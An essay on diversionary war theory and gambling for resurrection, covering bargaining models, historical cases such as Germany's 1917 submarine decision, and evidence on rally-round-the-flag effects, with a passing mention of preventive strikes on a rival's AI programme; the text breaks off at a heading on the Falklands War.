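# Diversionary war and gambling for resurrection: do insecure leaders start conflicts, and would they strike a rival's AI programme?

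## What the theory claims

Diversionary war is a conflict that a leader starts or escalates abroad mainly to improve his or her position at home. Sociologists and political scientists have argued about the idea for most of a century, and older writers often call it the scapegoat theory of war. The question is whether a president facing a recession, protests in the capital, and party colleagues counting the votes needed to replace him or her is more likely to order a military strike on a foreign country than in a quieter year.

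Gambling for resurrection is a narrower idea: taking a risk with poor odds because success would save the leader's position and failure would leave the leader little worse off than doing nothing. A football team that is a goal down in the last minute sends its goalkeeper forward for the same reason, since conceding a second goal would still mean a loss. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied the phrase to heads of state who know far more than their citizens do about a foreign intervention. Leaders can also gamble within a war they are already fighting. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, apply the logic to Germany's leaders in the First World War, who launched unrestricted submarine warfare knowing that it would probably bring the United States in against them.

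Both ideas concern insecure leaders, meaning those with a high chance of losing office soon. How they would lose it also matters. Regular removal follows the rules, through an election, a term limit or a party vote. Forcible removal comes through a coup, a revolt or an assassination, and a leader who expects it may also fear prison or death.

The two ideas differ in what the leader needs from the public. In its usual form, diversion depends on a rally effect, a short rise in public approval of a leader during an international crisis or war. A highly public confrontation over a disputed island might be enough, even with little fighting and no settlement. A leader who is gambling for resurrection doesn't need an early rise in support, but does need a successful outcome. The two kinds of leader should therefore choose different opponents. The Peace Science Digest, which summarises conflict research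 for general readers, points out that a leader seeking a rally cannot target a friendly state, because that would only add to the pressure at home. The leader needs an enemy whom the public already dislikes. Haynes (2017), in *Diversionary conflict*, predicts that leaders who want a rally will target rivals, neighbours and other traditional enemies, while those who need to prove their competence will take on powerful states, since beating a weak one proves little.

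### Preventive strikes and mixed motives

A preventive strike is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive strike is meant to forestall an imminent attack. The motive for a preventive strike is a shift of power between states, so even a leader who is completely secure in office could have it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why such a shift can make diplomacy fail. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still can.

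In practice the same decision can serve both purposes. In *Domestic Politics and War*, a 1988 review of the field, the political scientist Levy suggests that leaders who face military decline abroad and division at home may be especially willing to gamble on a war that might solve both problems. He cites the historian Fritz Fischer and others, who read Germany's conduct in 1914 this way. The motives are hard to separate afterwards, partly because the two problems have common causes. Economic failure, for example, can both weaken a state against its rivals and cause protests at home. A leader who acts for private reasons will also still justify the decision publicly on grounds of national security, and that justification may be true but incomplete.

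This overlap now matters in practice. The United States and China are competing over artificial intelligence, and some strategists expect the contest to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. A government that feared its rival would get there first might consider a preventive strike, either attacking the rival's data centres or sabotaging its work. The literature on insecure leaders may help to settle whether weakness in China or political instability in the United States would make such a strike more likely, make it less likely, or have no effect.

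### The puzzle of a costly war

War is risky and destroys things that both sides would rather keep, so two rational governments ought to be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* made their failure to do so the central problem for any theory of why wars happen.

Suppose, for example, that two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. State A has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it in a war, and fighting would cost each side the equivalent of 10. War is then worth 50 to A (60 minus 10) and 30 to B (40 minus 10). Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting. This span is the bargaining range, the set of peaceful deals that both sides prefer to war because war is costly. Its width, 20, is the sum of the two sides' costs.

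Fearon and Powell explain war by problems between the two states. One side may be hiding its strength or resolve, or may be unable to commit to a deal. Diversionary theory explains war by a gap between the leader's interests and the country's within one of the states. The leader of A may get a private benefit from conflict, which the country does not share. Suppose a war would rescue the leader's failing re-election campaign, and the leader values this as much as 15 units of territory. The least the leader will accept then rises from 50 to 65. B will concede up to 70, so a deal is still possible, but B has to give up more. If the rescue is worth 25 units, the leader's minimum rises to 75, which is more than B will concede, so the bargaining range is empty.

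A selfish leader therefore produces a war only if the private benefit outweighs what both sides would lose by fighting, as the leader counts those losses. A leader who escapes the losses needs a smaller benefit. One who feels none of A's losses values war at 60 instead of 50 before adding the private benefit, so any benefit over 10 is enough.

If B makes a large concession to avoid war, A's leader can present it at home as a triumph and gain politically without fighting, a problem that advocates of the theory do not always address. The leader's private benefit leads to war only when it comes from the fighting itself, or from an outcome that no opponent would concede in negotiations. Gambling for resurrection is the second case. A leader whose party will forgive nothing short of complete victory gains nothing from a settlement at 65, and may prefer a one-in-ten chance of taking everything.

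### How a conflict could help a leader

The oldest proposed mechanism is group cohesion, in which people close ranks when an outsider threatens them. This is puzzling because ordinary citizens bear most of a war's hardship and might be expected to resent whoever brought it on. Theiler's *The microfoundations of diversionary conflict* addresses the puzzle with social identity theory, the psychological theory that people draw part of their self-regard from the groups they belong to. Münster and Staal's *War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside* (2011) explains cohesion without relying on psychology. In its model, the members of each group divide their resources among producing goods, fighting other groups and fighting one another. Heavy fighting between groups leaves less fighting within them, and the members choose enough conflict with outsiders to keep the peace inside.

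A war distracts citizens by pushing inflation or a corruption scandal off the front page. This helps the government even if citizens feel no warmer towards it. But their attention drifts back, usually to the same problems.

Blaming a foreign enemy also gives people a different explanation for their troubles, such as that saboteurs or a neighbour's embargo caused the shortages. A leader can do much of this with speeches alone, so anyone who explains a war this way has to show why speeches were not enough.

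A show of competence can change what citizens believe about the leader's ability. Voters or party elders who have watched a government mismanage the economy may think better of it if it wins a difficult fight. This channel depends more than the others on the military result, and it is the logic behind gambling for resurrection.

War can also serve as a pretext for repression. Levy quotes the historian Georges Michon, who thought that going to war in 1792 promised the French government "dictatorial powers" and a chance to eliminate its enemies. A leader who uses war this way can rely on emergency laws, censorship and the arrest of opponents instead of persuading the public, so the strategy could work even if most people still disliked the leader.

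None of the five requires a new war. The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago, describes research that assumes a leader with diversionary motives does best with an existing crisis, because escalating one is easier than creating one. That is a reason to look for diversion in old disputes that escalate as much as in surprise attacks.

### Origins, and the opposite claim

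The German sociologist Georg Simmel gave the first systematic account of the group cohesion argument. He held that conflict with outsiders makes a group more united and more centralised. For a divided country, he argued, a war might be the last chance to overcome its divisions, or else it would break the country up for good. In 1956 the American sociologist Lewis Coser added two conditions. The group must already have some minimum of unity, and its members must see the threat as aimed at all of them. If either condition fails, an outside conflict will deepen the split.

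Levy complained that researchers kept citing Coser but left his conditions out of their tests. His review found that historians had repeatedly identified leaders who seemed to want war for domestic reasons, such as the Russian interior minister who hoped, before the war with Japan in 1904, for "a short victorious war to stem the tide of revolution". Political scientists who correlated domestic unrest with foreign conflict across many countries, however, mostly found no link. Levy attributed much of this disagreement to the statistical studies, which had little theory behind them and most of which covered only the years 1955 to 1960. He tentatively concluded that the link was stronger than they implied. He developed the criticism further in *The Diversionary Theory of War* (1989), a handbook chapter.

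Coser's conditions also point to a disagreement within the theory about which leaders are most dangerous. The historian Arno Mayer, whom Levy discusses, reasoned that rulers know a war can tear a badly divided country apart, so they hold back when tensions are acute or defeat is likely. On that view, leaders in moderate trouble are the most dangerous. Gambling for resurrection implies instead that the closer leaders are to removal, the less they have to lose from a defeat and the more attractive a war they are unlikely to win becomes. Studies that group all troubled leaders together could easily miss both patterns.

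Levy also raised the problem of who counts as the leader. Often a single faction wants a confrontation to use against another faction, whereas Mayer wrote as if a fairly united upper class were defending its position. Levy's example, taken from the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, is the group at the Russian court that pushed for expansion in Korea to undermine the finance minister, Sergei Witte.

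The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in 1973 that trouble at home has more often led neighbours to attack a state than led that state to attack them, because neighbours see its turmoil as an opportunity. A milder version of this process is emboldening, in which a rival becomes more assertive because it sees a state as divided or weak. Levy considered it unresolved whether troubled states more often attack or are attacked, and noted that one can lead to the other. An opportunistic attack gives the troubled state's rulers a real enemy, which they can use for their own purposes. He thought this especially useful to revolutionary regimes, and named France in 1792, Russia in 1918 and Iran in 1980.

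### What would count as evidence

Given Blainey's objection, a simple correlation between unrest and war is weak evidence that insecure leaders start wars. The unrest may have led the leader to attack, or led a foreign power to attack the leader. Or the war may have come first and caused the unrest through taxes and conscription. A useful test has to establish which side moved first and whether the unrest came before the war. Most statistical studies use the militarized dispute as their unit of analysis, meaning an incident in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The better studies separate the state that started the dispute from its target.

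The theory gains support if leaders start or escalate more disputes as their hold on office weakens, while the military balance and the rival's behaviour stay the same. *Diversionary Escalation* attempts such a test with data on 1.8 million conflict incidents in eastern Ukraine from 2015 to 2022. Its results suggest that Russia's government used separatist violence to draw attention away from protest at home. Records of private deliberation would be stronger evidence still if they showed ministers weighing their own political survival and treating the foreign dispute as a convenience. A rise in a leader's poll ratings after fighting begins is much weaker evidence, because a leader who fought for other reasons would benefit too.

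The theory is weakened if secure leaders fight as often as insecure ones, or if a government with no domestic worries would clearly have done the same thing in the same position. The evidence against it is especially strong when it fails in cases that should be easy for it to explain. Fravel (2010), in *The Limits of Diversion*, examined two such cases, Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974, and found little sign of diversion in either.

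Even if a study finds no link between leaders' insecurity and conflict, the result can mislead. Foreign governments can also see when a leader is in trouble at home, and may practise strategic conflict avoidance, staying out of quarrels with a leader who they think would welcome one. An embattled president might then want a confrontation but find no opponent, and the record for that year would show no dispute.

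## Why an insecure leader might accept bad odds

### Judging leaders by results

Citizens deciding whether to keep a leader after a war can see how the war turned out, but they rarely know what the leader knew before it from intelligence reports and generals' private estimates. Downs and Rocke treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal, here the citizens) relies on another (the agent, here the leader) whose work it cannot fully check.

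The citizens cannot tell whether the decision was sensible at the time, so they judge the leader by the outcome. This is unfair to a leader who made the best available choice but was unlucky, and the country may lose a good leader as a result. The rule is still useful because the citizens in the model do not know whether their leader is adventurous or timid, and the threat of dismissal restrains the adventurous ones.

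Suppose a country is losing a war and the enemy offers a peace that would require it to give up one province, while fighting on would probably mean losing two. Fully informed citizens would want to settle. But a leader who signs has visibly lost the war and will be removed from office for it, and losing a second province would not make that punishment worse. Fighting on leaves some chance of a recovery. This is gambling for resurrection in Downs and Rocke's original sense, which concerns prolonging wars more than starting them.

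Citizens could remove the temptation to prolong a losing war by promising to forgive any leader who makes peace in time. But an adventurous leader could then start a war knowing that they could end it without being punished. Downs and Rocke call the effect paradoxical because the threat of punishment that stops leaders from starting reckless wars also stops them from ending lost ones.

### When a leader will fight

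A simple rule extends this reasoning to the start of a war. Let *s* be the leader's chance of keeping office without fighting, *w* the chance after a victory and *l* the chance after a defeat. If the chance of victory is *p*, going to war gives the leader an overall chance of *pw* + (1 − *p*)*l*. A leader who cares only about keeping office fights when this is greater than *s*, which means when

*p* > (*s* − *l*) / (*w* − *l*).

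The top of the fraction is what the leader would lose in a defeat, and the bottom is the difference between winning and losing. The numbers in the table and in the other worked examples below are invented for illustration.

| | Insecure leader | Secure leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of keeping office without fighting (*s*) | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| After a victory (*w*) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| After a defeat (*l*) | 0.05 | 0.40 |
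| Chance of victory needed before fighting pays | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Chance of keeping office by fighting at *p* = 0.3 | 0.275 | 0.565 |

The insecure leader fights if the chance of winning is above 0.15 divided by 0.75, or 20 per cent, while the secure leader needs a chance above 0.45 divided by 0.55, or about 82 per cent. If the army has a 30 per cent chance of winning, only the insecure leader fights.

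Suppose also that a victory is worth +10 to the country and a defeat −20. At a 30 per cent chance of victory, the country loses 11 on average (a gain of 3 minus a loss of 14). It needs a two-in-three chance of victory to break even. The insecure leader will therefore accept many wars that are bad for the country. The secure leader makes the opposite mistake and refuses wars with a 67 to 82 per cent chance of victory, which would benefit the country on average. Downs and Rocke worried about overly passive leaders as well as overly aggressive ones.

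The insecure leader's threshold is low because they have little to lose from defeat. A leader with a 20 per cent chance of keeping office can lose at most 20 percentage points, whereas the secure leader in this example loses 45 and could lose more.

A weak hold on office gives a leader reason to fight only if victory could save them. Suppose victory would raise the leader's chance of staying in office from 5 to 8 per cent, and defeat would lower it to 2. The leader would need at least an even chance of winning for war not to reduce that chance, and even certain victory would add only three percentage points. Presidents in their final term can't run again, so winning a war can't help them get re-elected.

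The rule also assumes that the leader is completely selfish. A war with a 30 per cent chance of victory improves the insecure leader's prospects by only 7.5 percentage points. A leader with some concern for the country might well refuse to inflict an average loss of 11 on it for so small a gain. The temptation grows with the chance of victory, so the wars that insecure leaders start should usually not look hopeless.

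### Gambling without ignorant citizens

Goemans and Fey reach a similar conclusion even though everyone in their model knows how the war is going and what each leader wants. The problem is that a leader's supporters cannot commit to keeping someone who brings home a bad result. They might be better off if they could, but once the bad result has arrived they have no reason to keep such a promise.

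In the model, the leader stays in power only if a majority of a group called the selectorate backs them. Each member is more likely to do so if the dispute ends well. The leader's chance of survival therefore follows an S-shaped curve as the result improves. It stays close to zero while results are bad, rises steeply around the point where the majority is in doubt, and flattens out once the leader is safe.

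This shape makes risk attractive to some leaders and not to others. Suppose the expected result of a war would give each member of a selectorate of 200 a 40 per cent chance of backing the leader. A majority is then almost impossible. A strategy with the same average result but a wider spread might make each member's chance either 30 or 50 per cent, with equal probability. The bad case makes little difference, since the leader would almost certainly have lost anyway, while the good case gives about an even chance of a majority. The leader's chance of survival therefore rises from nearly nothing to about one in four. For a leader who starts at 60 per cent, the same kind of gamble, between 50 and 70, lowers the chance of survival from near certainty to about three in four.

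Neither leader has an unusual taste for danger, and either would behave like the other if they swapped positions. Goemans and Fey contrast this with Downs and Rocke, whose results depend partly on whether a leader is adventurous or timid by nature. The same point answers Fearon's objection that leaders who welcome risk are rare. He meant leaders who would welcome it in any situation, whereas these leaders want it only when the expected result would remove them from office.

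If a losing leader could design any gamble, the best one would end in either total defeat or a result just good enough to hold the majority. With the numbers above, the leader would survive about two times in three. Real commanders have cruder options, such as stripping one part of the front to mass troops for a breakthrough elsewhere, introducing an untried weapon, or starting a limited war that might grow into a larger one. Goemans and Fey concede that the ideal gamble may not exist in practice, but they argue that a leader would still gamble even if doing so somewhat worsened the average result.

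Goemans and Fey's model also includes an opponent, who could offer a better peace and make the gamble unnecessary. Suppose the leader on the losing side needs two thirds of whatever is in dispute to keep a majority, and the leader on the winning side needs half. These add up to more than the whole, so no division keeps both leaders in office, and the winning leader will let the other side gamble rather than concede enough for peace. If the losing leader needs only 40 per cent, any division that gives the winner between 50 and 60 per cent keeps both in office. Goemans and Fey prove more generally that, when the selectorate is large, the side that is ahead makes the concessions needed for peace only if the outcome matters more to its own supporters than to the other side's.

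The proof makes the strong simplifying assumptions that fighting itself causes no losses, that each leader cares only about holding office, and that only one of the two can propose a settlement. Goemans and Fey expect the main result to hold if both sides can make offers, but they do not prove it.

### Germany's decision in January 1917

Goemans and Fey illustrate the mechanism with Germany in the First World War. By the end of 1916 Germany's leaders doubted that they could win by ordinary means. They also feared what they called an insufficient peace, which would bring the population nothing but higher taxes in return for its sacrifices. The conservative elite refused to share power with the growing socialist movement and planned instead to compensate the workers with spoils of war, namely land for settlement and indemnities from the defeated, so a peace without spoils might bring down the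 monarchy.

Unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning, looked like the only remaining way to get those terms. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed it as an all-or-nothing gamble. When he asked the naval staff what position Germany would be in if their forecasts proved wrong, they asked what position he expected it to be in by autumn if it did not use the submarines. On 8 January 1917 Field Marshal Hindenburg summed up a meeting with the naval command by noting, "We count upon war with America". The Kaiser's council approved the campaign the next day.

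Britain could have tried to prevent this by offering generous terms, and its ministers knew about the submarine threat. But in December David Lloyd George, the new prime minister, had demanded full restitution and reparations, along with guarantees that in practice meant destroying the Prussian military elite. He expected to win eventually, and he had another way to reward British workers, because his government was preparing the reform that more than doubled the electorate in 1918. Germany's rulers depended more than he did on the exact terms of peace for their survival, and they needed far better terms than their army was likely to win.

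Goemans and Fey consider two rival explanations. The first is that Germany meant the campaign to signal resolve, but it had already tried unrestricted submarine warfare in 1915 and 1916 and backed down both times, so Britain would have learned little from a third attempt. The second is that Germany wanted a stronger position because it did not trust its enemies to keep a peace, but it was willing to restore Belgium on certain conditions, even though that would have made its western border harder to defend.

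A third explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that even a government with no worries at home might take a desperate risk if it thought defeat was otherwise certain. General Ludendorff, who ran the war effort with Hindenburg, believed that Germany would lose a long war, and the navy promised that its submarine campaign would force Britain to negotiate before American troops could affect the outcome. If the two men believed the promise, they would have expected the campaign to improve the country's prospects as well as their own. Other officials, including the interior minister Karl Helfferich, had predicted catastrophe, which supports the view that the campaign was a gamble. The strongest evidence for a domestic motive is the elite's insistence on spoils, because this made a modest peace unacceptable.

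### Proving competence

The models so far assume that victory helps a leader. Richards and co-authors (1993), in *Good Times, Bad Times, and the Diversionary Use of Force*, argue that it should, because citizens cannot observe a leader's ability directly and so infer it from results.

Suppose the public thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its president is competent, and will keep the president only if this rises above 50 per cent. Against a strong opponent, a competent president wins 60 per cent of the time and an incompetent one 20 per cent. After a victory, the public should raise its estimate to about 56 per cent, which is enough to keep the president. After a defeat, it should lower the estimate to about 18 per cent, but the president was going to lose office anyway. Fighting therefore gives the president a 32 per cent chance of staying in office, rather than none.

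Beating a weak opponent does little to prove a leader's competence. If competent presidents beat it 95 per cent of the time and incompetent ones 90 per cent, a victory raises the estimated chance that the president is competent only from 30 to 31 per cent. Haynes therefore predicts that leaders who need to prove themselves will choose powerful opponents, which means deliberately choosing fights they are likely to lose.

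A difficulty with this argument is that if only failing leaders picked fights, a sensible public would treat the decision to fight as evidence of failure and attribute a victory to luck. Victory can signal competence only if competent leaders also fight often enough that the public is unsure which kind of leader it has.

Smith (1996), in *Diversionary Foreign Policy in Democratic Systems*, argues that leaders are most tempted to distort foreign policy when a success abroad could change an election result, especially shortly before the vote. An incumbent who is sure to win has no reason to do so, and neither does one who is sure to lose whatever happens abroad. The most dangerous democratic leader would then be one who is behind but could still win. This fits the threshold rule, since victory abroad must be able to save the leader. It also resembles Arno Mayer's view that moderate trouble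 is more dangerous than extreme trouble, although Mayer had different reasons.

In *The Political Economy of Warfare*, Glaeser (2006) describes how a leader can benefit from a war before it ends. In his model, voters already know how good the incumbent is at running a war but know nothing about the challenger's ability. This hardly matters in peacetime, but during a war it is dangerous to replace a capable war leader with an unknown one. An unpopular incumbent who is good at war can therefore start one to make that skill matter to voters. Glaeser contrasts this with an earlier model by the economists Hess and Orphanides, in which leaders fight to reveal their ability.

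The election in Glaeser's model takes place before the war ends, so the incumbent is not really gambling on victory. But governing a country at war is unpleasant. Suppose war makes holding office a fifth less valuable, and the challenger supports the war too. An incumbent with a 20 per cent chance of re-election will start the war if it adds more than 5 percentage points to that chance. An incumbent with an 80 per cent chance would need to gain more than 20 points, which is impossible. Insecurity again makes war more attractive, because an incumbent who will probably stay in office will probably also have to govern during the war.

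Dictators usually get more out of office than elected leaders do. If war reduced the value of office by only a twentieth, a dictator with a 20 per cent chance of staying in power would fight to raise that chance by little more than one percentage point. Glaeser offers dictators' greater rewards from office as one reason why dictatorships fight more wars, alongside their control of the press.

Opposition politicians can have similar motives. When voters can be persuaded that a foreign country is a threat, a challenger with little chance of winning office can gain support by demanding a war they will probably never have to run. The incumbent may then go to war to avoid losing support to the challenger.

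### What happens after office

An American president who loses an election goes home, but a dictator who loses power in a coup may face exile, prison or death. Chiozza and Goemans (2011), in *Leaders and International Conflict*, argue that this difference determines which insecure leaders fight. Leaders who fear being removed by force have a strong private reason to go to war, while those who expect to leave office by regular means have much less to gain. They tested this argument statistically across many countries.

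The threshold rule counts only the chance of keeping office, not what happens to a leader who loses it. To include this, suppose staying in office is worth 100 to the leader, a safe retirement 60, and prison or death 0. Three leaders each have the same chances of keeping office as the insecure leader in the table.

A dictator who will go to prison however he loses power has nothing extra to fear from defeat, so he fights if the chance of victory is above 20 per cent, as before. For a prime minister who can retire safely after losing an election but would face trial after losing a war, doing nothing is worth 68, because she will probably retire comfortably, and losing a war is worth only 5. Fighting is her better choice only if the chance of victory is above 72 per cent, although she is just as likely as the dictator to lose office.

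A president who can retire safely even after losing a war also gains from fighting when the chance of victory is above 20 per cent, but gains less than the dictator. At a 30 per cent chance, fighting adds 3 points to the value of the president's prospects and 7.5 to the dictator's. If the strain of running a war, or a bad conscience, takes 5 points from each of them, the president stays at peace and the dictator still fights.

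The dictator is therefore more willing to go to war because survival is worth more to him and defeat adds no further punishment. But defeat can add punishment for a leader who fears a coup. Goemans and Fey point out that a leader who falls after total defeat may suffer a much worse fate than one who falls after a moderate setback, a difference their model leaves out. A dictator who could still negotiate a comfortable exile has a good deal to lose by fighting, but he has little reason to stop once that offer is gone.

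A war can also protect a leader from revolt while it is still being fought. Liporace (2021), in *When Conflict is a Political Strategy*, models a population that is reluctant to rebel during a war because an uprising would weaken the country's defences. The leader can then impose harsh policies that would cause a revolt in peacetime. In this model, people who rally to the government are acting rationally, and a leader may create international tension solely to gain this protection. It depends on citizens fearing the foreign enemy more than their own government. Soldiers may also calculate differently, since a war gives them weapons and money, and a general who wins one can become a rival to the leader.

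### Whether the target can buy the leader off

This does not yet explain why a war would happen, because the other country can offer concessions. A neighbour that fears an attack might give an insecure leader the foreign success he or she needs without a war.

The political scientist Ahmer Tarar examined this problem in *Diversionary Incentives and the Bargaining Approach to War* (2006). When the target can respond, an insecure leader's need for a success might lead to a better deal for that leader instead of a war.

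For the insecure leader in the table, such a deal could require only a small concession. At a 30 per cent chance of victory, fighting raises that leader's chance of survival from 20 to 27.5 per cent. The target only has to offer something that raises it slightly more, perhaps fishing rights or a public apology. If the chance of victory were 60 per cent, fighting would give the leader an even chance of survival, and the target would have to offer far more. A leader willing to fight at worse odds should therefore accept a smaller concession, which should make a desperate gamble fairly easy to prevent unless something blocks the bargain.

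A rival's concession sometimes earns the leader no credit. Gottfried and Trager (2016), in *A Preference for War*, question the assumption that the public always prefers a larger share for its own side. People may prefer an even split because it seems fair, and hostile rhetoric from the other country can make any compromise look forced on their leader. A leader in that position may gain more from fighting than from a favourable agreement. Concessions are also poor evidence of competence in war, so they do little to reassure generals who doubt that the leader can command. A target may also be willing to give way only in private, to avoid embarrassment at home, when the leader needs a public triumph.

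In other cases the leader needs the war itself. If people refrain from revolt only while the country is fighting, as in Liporace's model, a concession that ends the crisis also ends the leader's protection from revolt. But leaders can also bear private costs of war that their countries do not, which makes a deal easier. Suppose state A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a territory worth 100. War is worth 50 to a country facing costs of 10. If A's leader fears that mobilising the army would invite a coup, and so faces costs of 25, war is worth only 35 to the leader. If state B will concede up to 70, as in the earlier example, the bargaining range grows from 20 to 35. The online course Game Theory 101's *Bargaining and Leaders* calls this possibility "peace through instability".

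A concession that the target country could bear may still bring down its government. A prime minister who gives up a disputed island to save a foreign leader may lose the next election. In Goemans and Fey's model, this happens when the two leaders' minimum requirements add up to more than the whole prize. It is most likely when both leaders are insecure and both publics care about the same thing.

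Even a concession the target could bear may be unwise, because a leader who survives by extracting one can demand another the next year, and no treaty can reliably prevent this. If the concession also strengthens the leader's army, the second demand will be harder to resist. Other neighbours may conclude that threats work. A target that expects a series of demands may prefer to fight now, as in the commitment problem Powell described.

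The target also has to know that the leader is desperate. Every leader has a reason to feign desperation, because leaders who seem desperate get better offers. Suppose the target thinks there is one chance in four that a threat is genuine, and that it would lose 8 by conceding and 20 in a war. Refusing brings an average loss of 5, so the target refuses, and one time in four it ends up in a war that both sides could have avoided. Gent (2009), in *Scapegoating Strategically*, models deterrence with uncertainty on both sides and finds that diversionary incentives in the attacking state lead to more wars.

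Bargaining can also change which country appears to start a dispute. Arena and Bak (2015), in *Diversionary Incentives, Rally Effects, and Crisis Bargaining*, use mechanism design, a branch of game theory that studies which outcomes are possible under any bargaining procedure. They conclude that leaders with diversionary incentives should, if anything, be more likely to become the targets of disputes, though only under restrictive conditions. Strategic conflict avoidance implies that such leaders should be less likely to become targets.

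## Whether conflict raises a leader's support

Diversion in its usual form works only if a leader can produce a rally effect at will. Most of the evidence on this comes from the United States, where Gallup has asked people since the 1940s whether they approve of how the president is handling the job. Researchers measure a rally as the rise in approval between a poll taken before a crisis and one taken soon after it begins.

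### How large rallies are

Mueller (1970), in *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson*, founded this research with about 300 Gallup readings from 1945 to January 1969. He counted an event as a rally point if it was international, involved the United States and its president directly, and was "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused". He used multiple regression to estimate the separate effects of rally points, time in office, economic slumps and war. Presidents generally lost popularity over time, and rallies briefly interrupted the decline. Ratings could rise even after a failure, as when John F. Kennedy's peaked after the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, although Mueller attributed this partly to Kennedy being new in office. Long wars reduced presidents' popularity, and Lyndon Johnson reckoned that Vietnam had lowered his rating by 20 points.

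The best-known rallies were very large. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) reports that support for Jimmy Carter rose 26 points after the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, and that support for George H. W. Bush rose about 30 points after the quick victory over Iraq in 1991. George W. Bush gained 39 points after the attacks of 11 September 2001, reaching 90 per cent. Carter and the elder Bush still lost their next elections.

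Such cases are rare. Morris (2026), in *I graphed every president's approval rating during "rally around the flag" events*, finds that only three conflicts clearly raised a president's net approval by ten points or more: the Gulf War (29 points), the Second World War (19) and the Iraq War (17). Net approval is the share who approve minus the share who disapprove, so a person who switches sides counts twice. A 17-point gain can mean that only 8 or 9 per cent of the public changed their minds.

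*The “Rally-'Round-the-Flag” Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force* (Murray, 2017) reviews attempts to measure the average change in a leader's support. Early studies put it at 5 to 7 points, but their samples favoured well-known crises, which are often well known because the public rallied. Later researchers instead used lists of events compiled for other purposes. Lian and Oneal (1993) found an average change of zero across all major American deployments of force short of combat from 1950 to 1984, and 2 to 3 points for the well-publicised ones. Oneal and Bryan (1995) found an average of 1.4 points across 41 crises.

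Baker and Oneal (2001), in *Patriotism or Opinion Leadership?*, studied militarized disputes from 1933 to 1992. Disputes that took place during a crisis, when the country was not already at war, raised approval by about 3.5 points on average. They concluded that a president could not count on more than 5 points even in the best circumstances. A single pair of polls could easily miss a rally this small, since the difference between two surveys of 1,500 people has a margin of error of about 4 points.

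Baker and Oneal found one reliable exception in full-scale wars, which produced large rallies but made up only 2 per cent of their cases. Murray infers that presidents have little reason to create crises for political gain, because small conflicts bring almost no support and large wars are dangerous and hard to control. That reasoning is less convincing for a leader gambling for resurrection.

### Why people rally

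Early researchers thought that rallies were a patriotic reflex. The political scientist Richard Brody doubted this because similar events had produced opposite reactions. Approval of the president fell after North Korea captured an American ship and its crew, but rose after Cambodia did the same.

Brody's explanation, known as opinion leadership, is that the public takes its cue from politicians. In the first days of a crisis the president has most of the information, so opposition leaders keep quiet or offer vague support. Journalists report what politicians in Washington say, so the news becomes unusually favourable to the president, and some people who normally disapprove change their minds. If the opposition keeps criticising, there may be no rally.

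The reaction to the September 2001 attacks revived the patriotic explanation. Trust in other national institutions rose along with the president's rating. The same had happened during the Gulf War, when approval of Congress and even opinions of the economy improved. Murray accepts both explanations, arguing that a grave threat makes people identify with the nation and that opposition politicians withhold criticism for fear of a public backlash. As the threat recedes, criticism resumes and people return to their party loyalties.

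Both explanations suggest that insecure leaders will find it hard to produce a rally. Murray cites Colaresi (2007), who argues that people are less likely to rally when something such as a scandal, falling popularity or an approaching election gives them reason to suspect the president's motives. A president would most want a diversion in these same circumstances.

### Being attacked and attacking

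Two of the three largest American rallies, in 1979 and 2001, followed attacks on Americans, so they are poor evidence that a leader can win support by attacking someone else. The 1991 war was an American offensive, but Iraq had invaded Kuwait first, and Murray notes that presidents gain more from force they can present as defensive or as restraining an aggressor. Of the large rallies, the one in 2003 comes closest to what diversionary theory requires, because the United States invaded Iraq without responding to an attack.

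Even being attacked does not reliably help a leader. In *Reassessing Gendered Reactions to Terrorist Attacks*, Horiuchi and Johnson (2026) found no rise in support for Theresa May, the British prime minister, after the Manchester bombing of May 2017, and none after major attacks in several African countries. They also cite a review by Godefroidt (2023), which found that governments gain modest support on average after terrorist attacks, though the American reaction in 2001 may account for most of that gain.

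A foreign threat may also increase group cohesion, the oldest of the proposed mechanisms, without giving a leader the support that diversion is meant to bring. Balcells, Tellez and Villamil (2023) found that Russia's invasion of Ukraine strengthened national identification among Spaniards, even in Catalonia and the Basque Country, but did not improve their view of Spain's political leaders.

### Interviews just before and just after a dispute

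Weeks may pass between one national poll and the next, so what looks like a rally may have some other cause. A natural experiment reduces this problem. When a dispute breaks out during a long survey, interviewers question some people just before it and others just after. If people fell into the two groups by chance, a difference in their approval of the leader should be due to the dispute.

*Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys* (Seo and Horiuchi, 2022) applied this method to 46 militarized disputes in 27 countries, using 34,118 survey responses. On average, the disputes lowered approval of the national leader. Approval fell less in some circumstances, but Seo and Horiuchi conclude that leaders cannot rely on disputes to gain support and generally lose support because of them.

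This evidence is stronger than the American averages because it covers many countries and makes a closer comparison. Its main limitation is that averaging across militarized disputes can hide large rallies in the few serious wars, since a dispute may be no more than a threat or a brief naval incident.

The method can also give a wrong estimate if opinion is already changing. Suppose a leader's approval is falling by half a point a day for reasons unrelated to the dispute, and interviews run for 15 days before it and 15 days after. The second group is interviewed 15 days later than the first on average, so approval will appear to have dropped by 7.5 points even if the dispute had no effect. Horiuchi and Johnson found this error in an earlier study of the Manchester bombing, which had reported a fall in support for Theresa May. Her ratings fell steadily throughout the survey, and once they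 allowed for that trend, the bombing had no statistically significant effect.

By contrast, *Do Korean-Japanese Historical Disputes Generate Rally Effects?* reports that South Korean presidents tend to gain in the polls when they quarrel with Japan over the history of its colonial rule. If a quarrel without force is enough, a leader who wants a rally has a much safer option than war.

### Thatcher and the Falklands War

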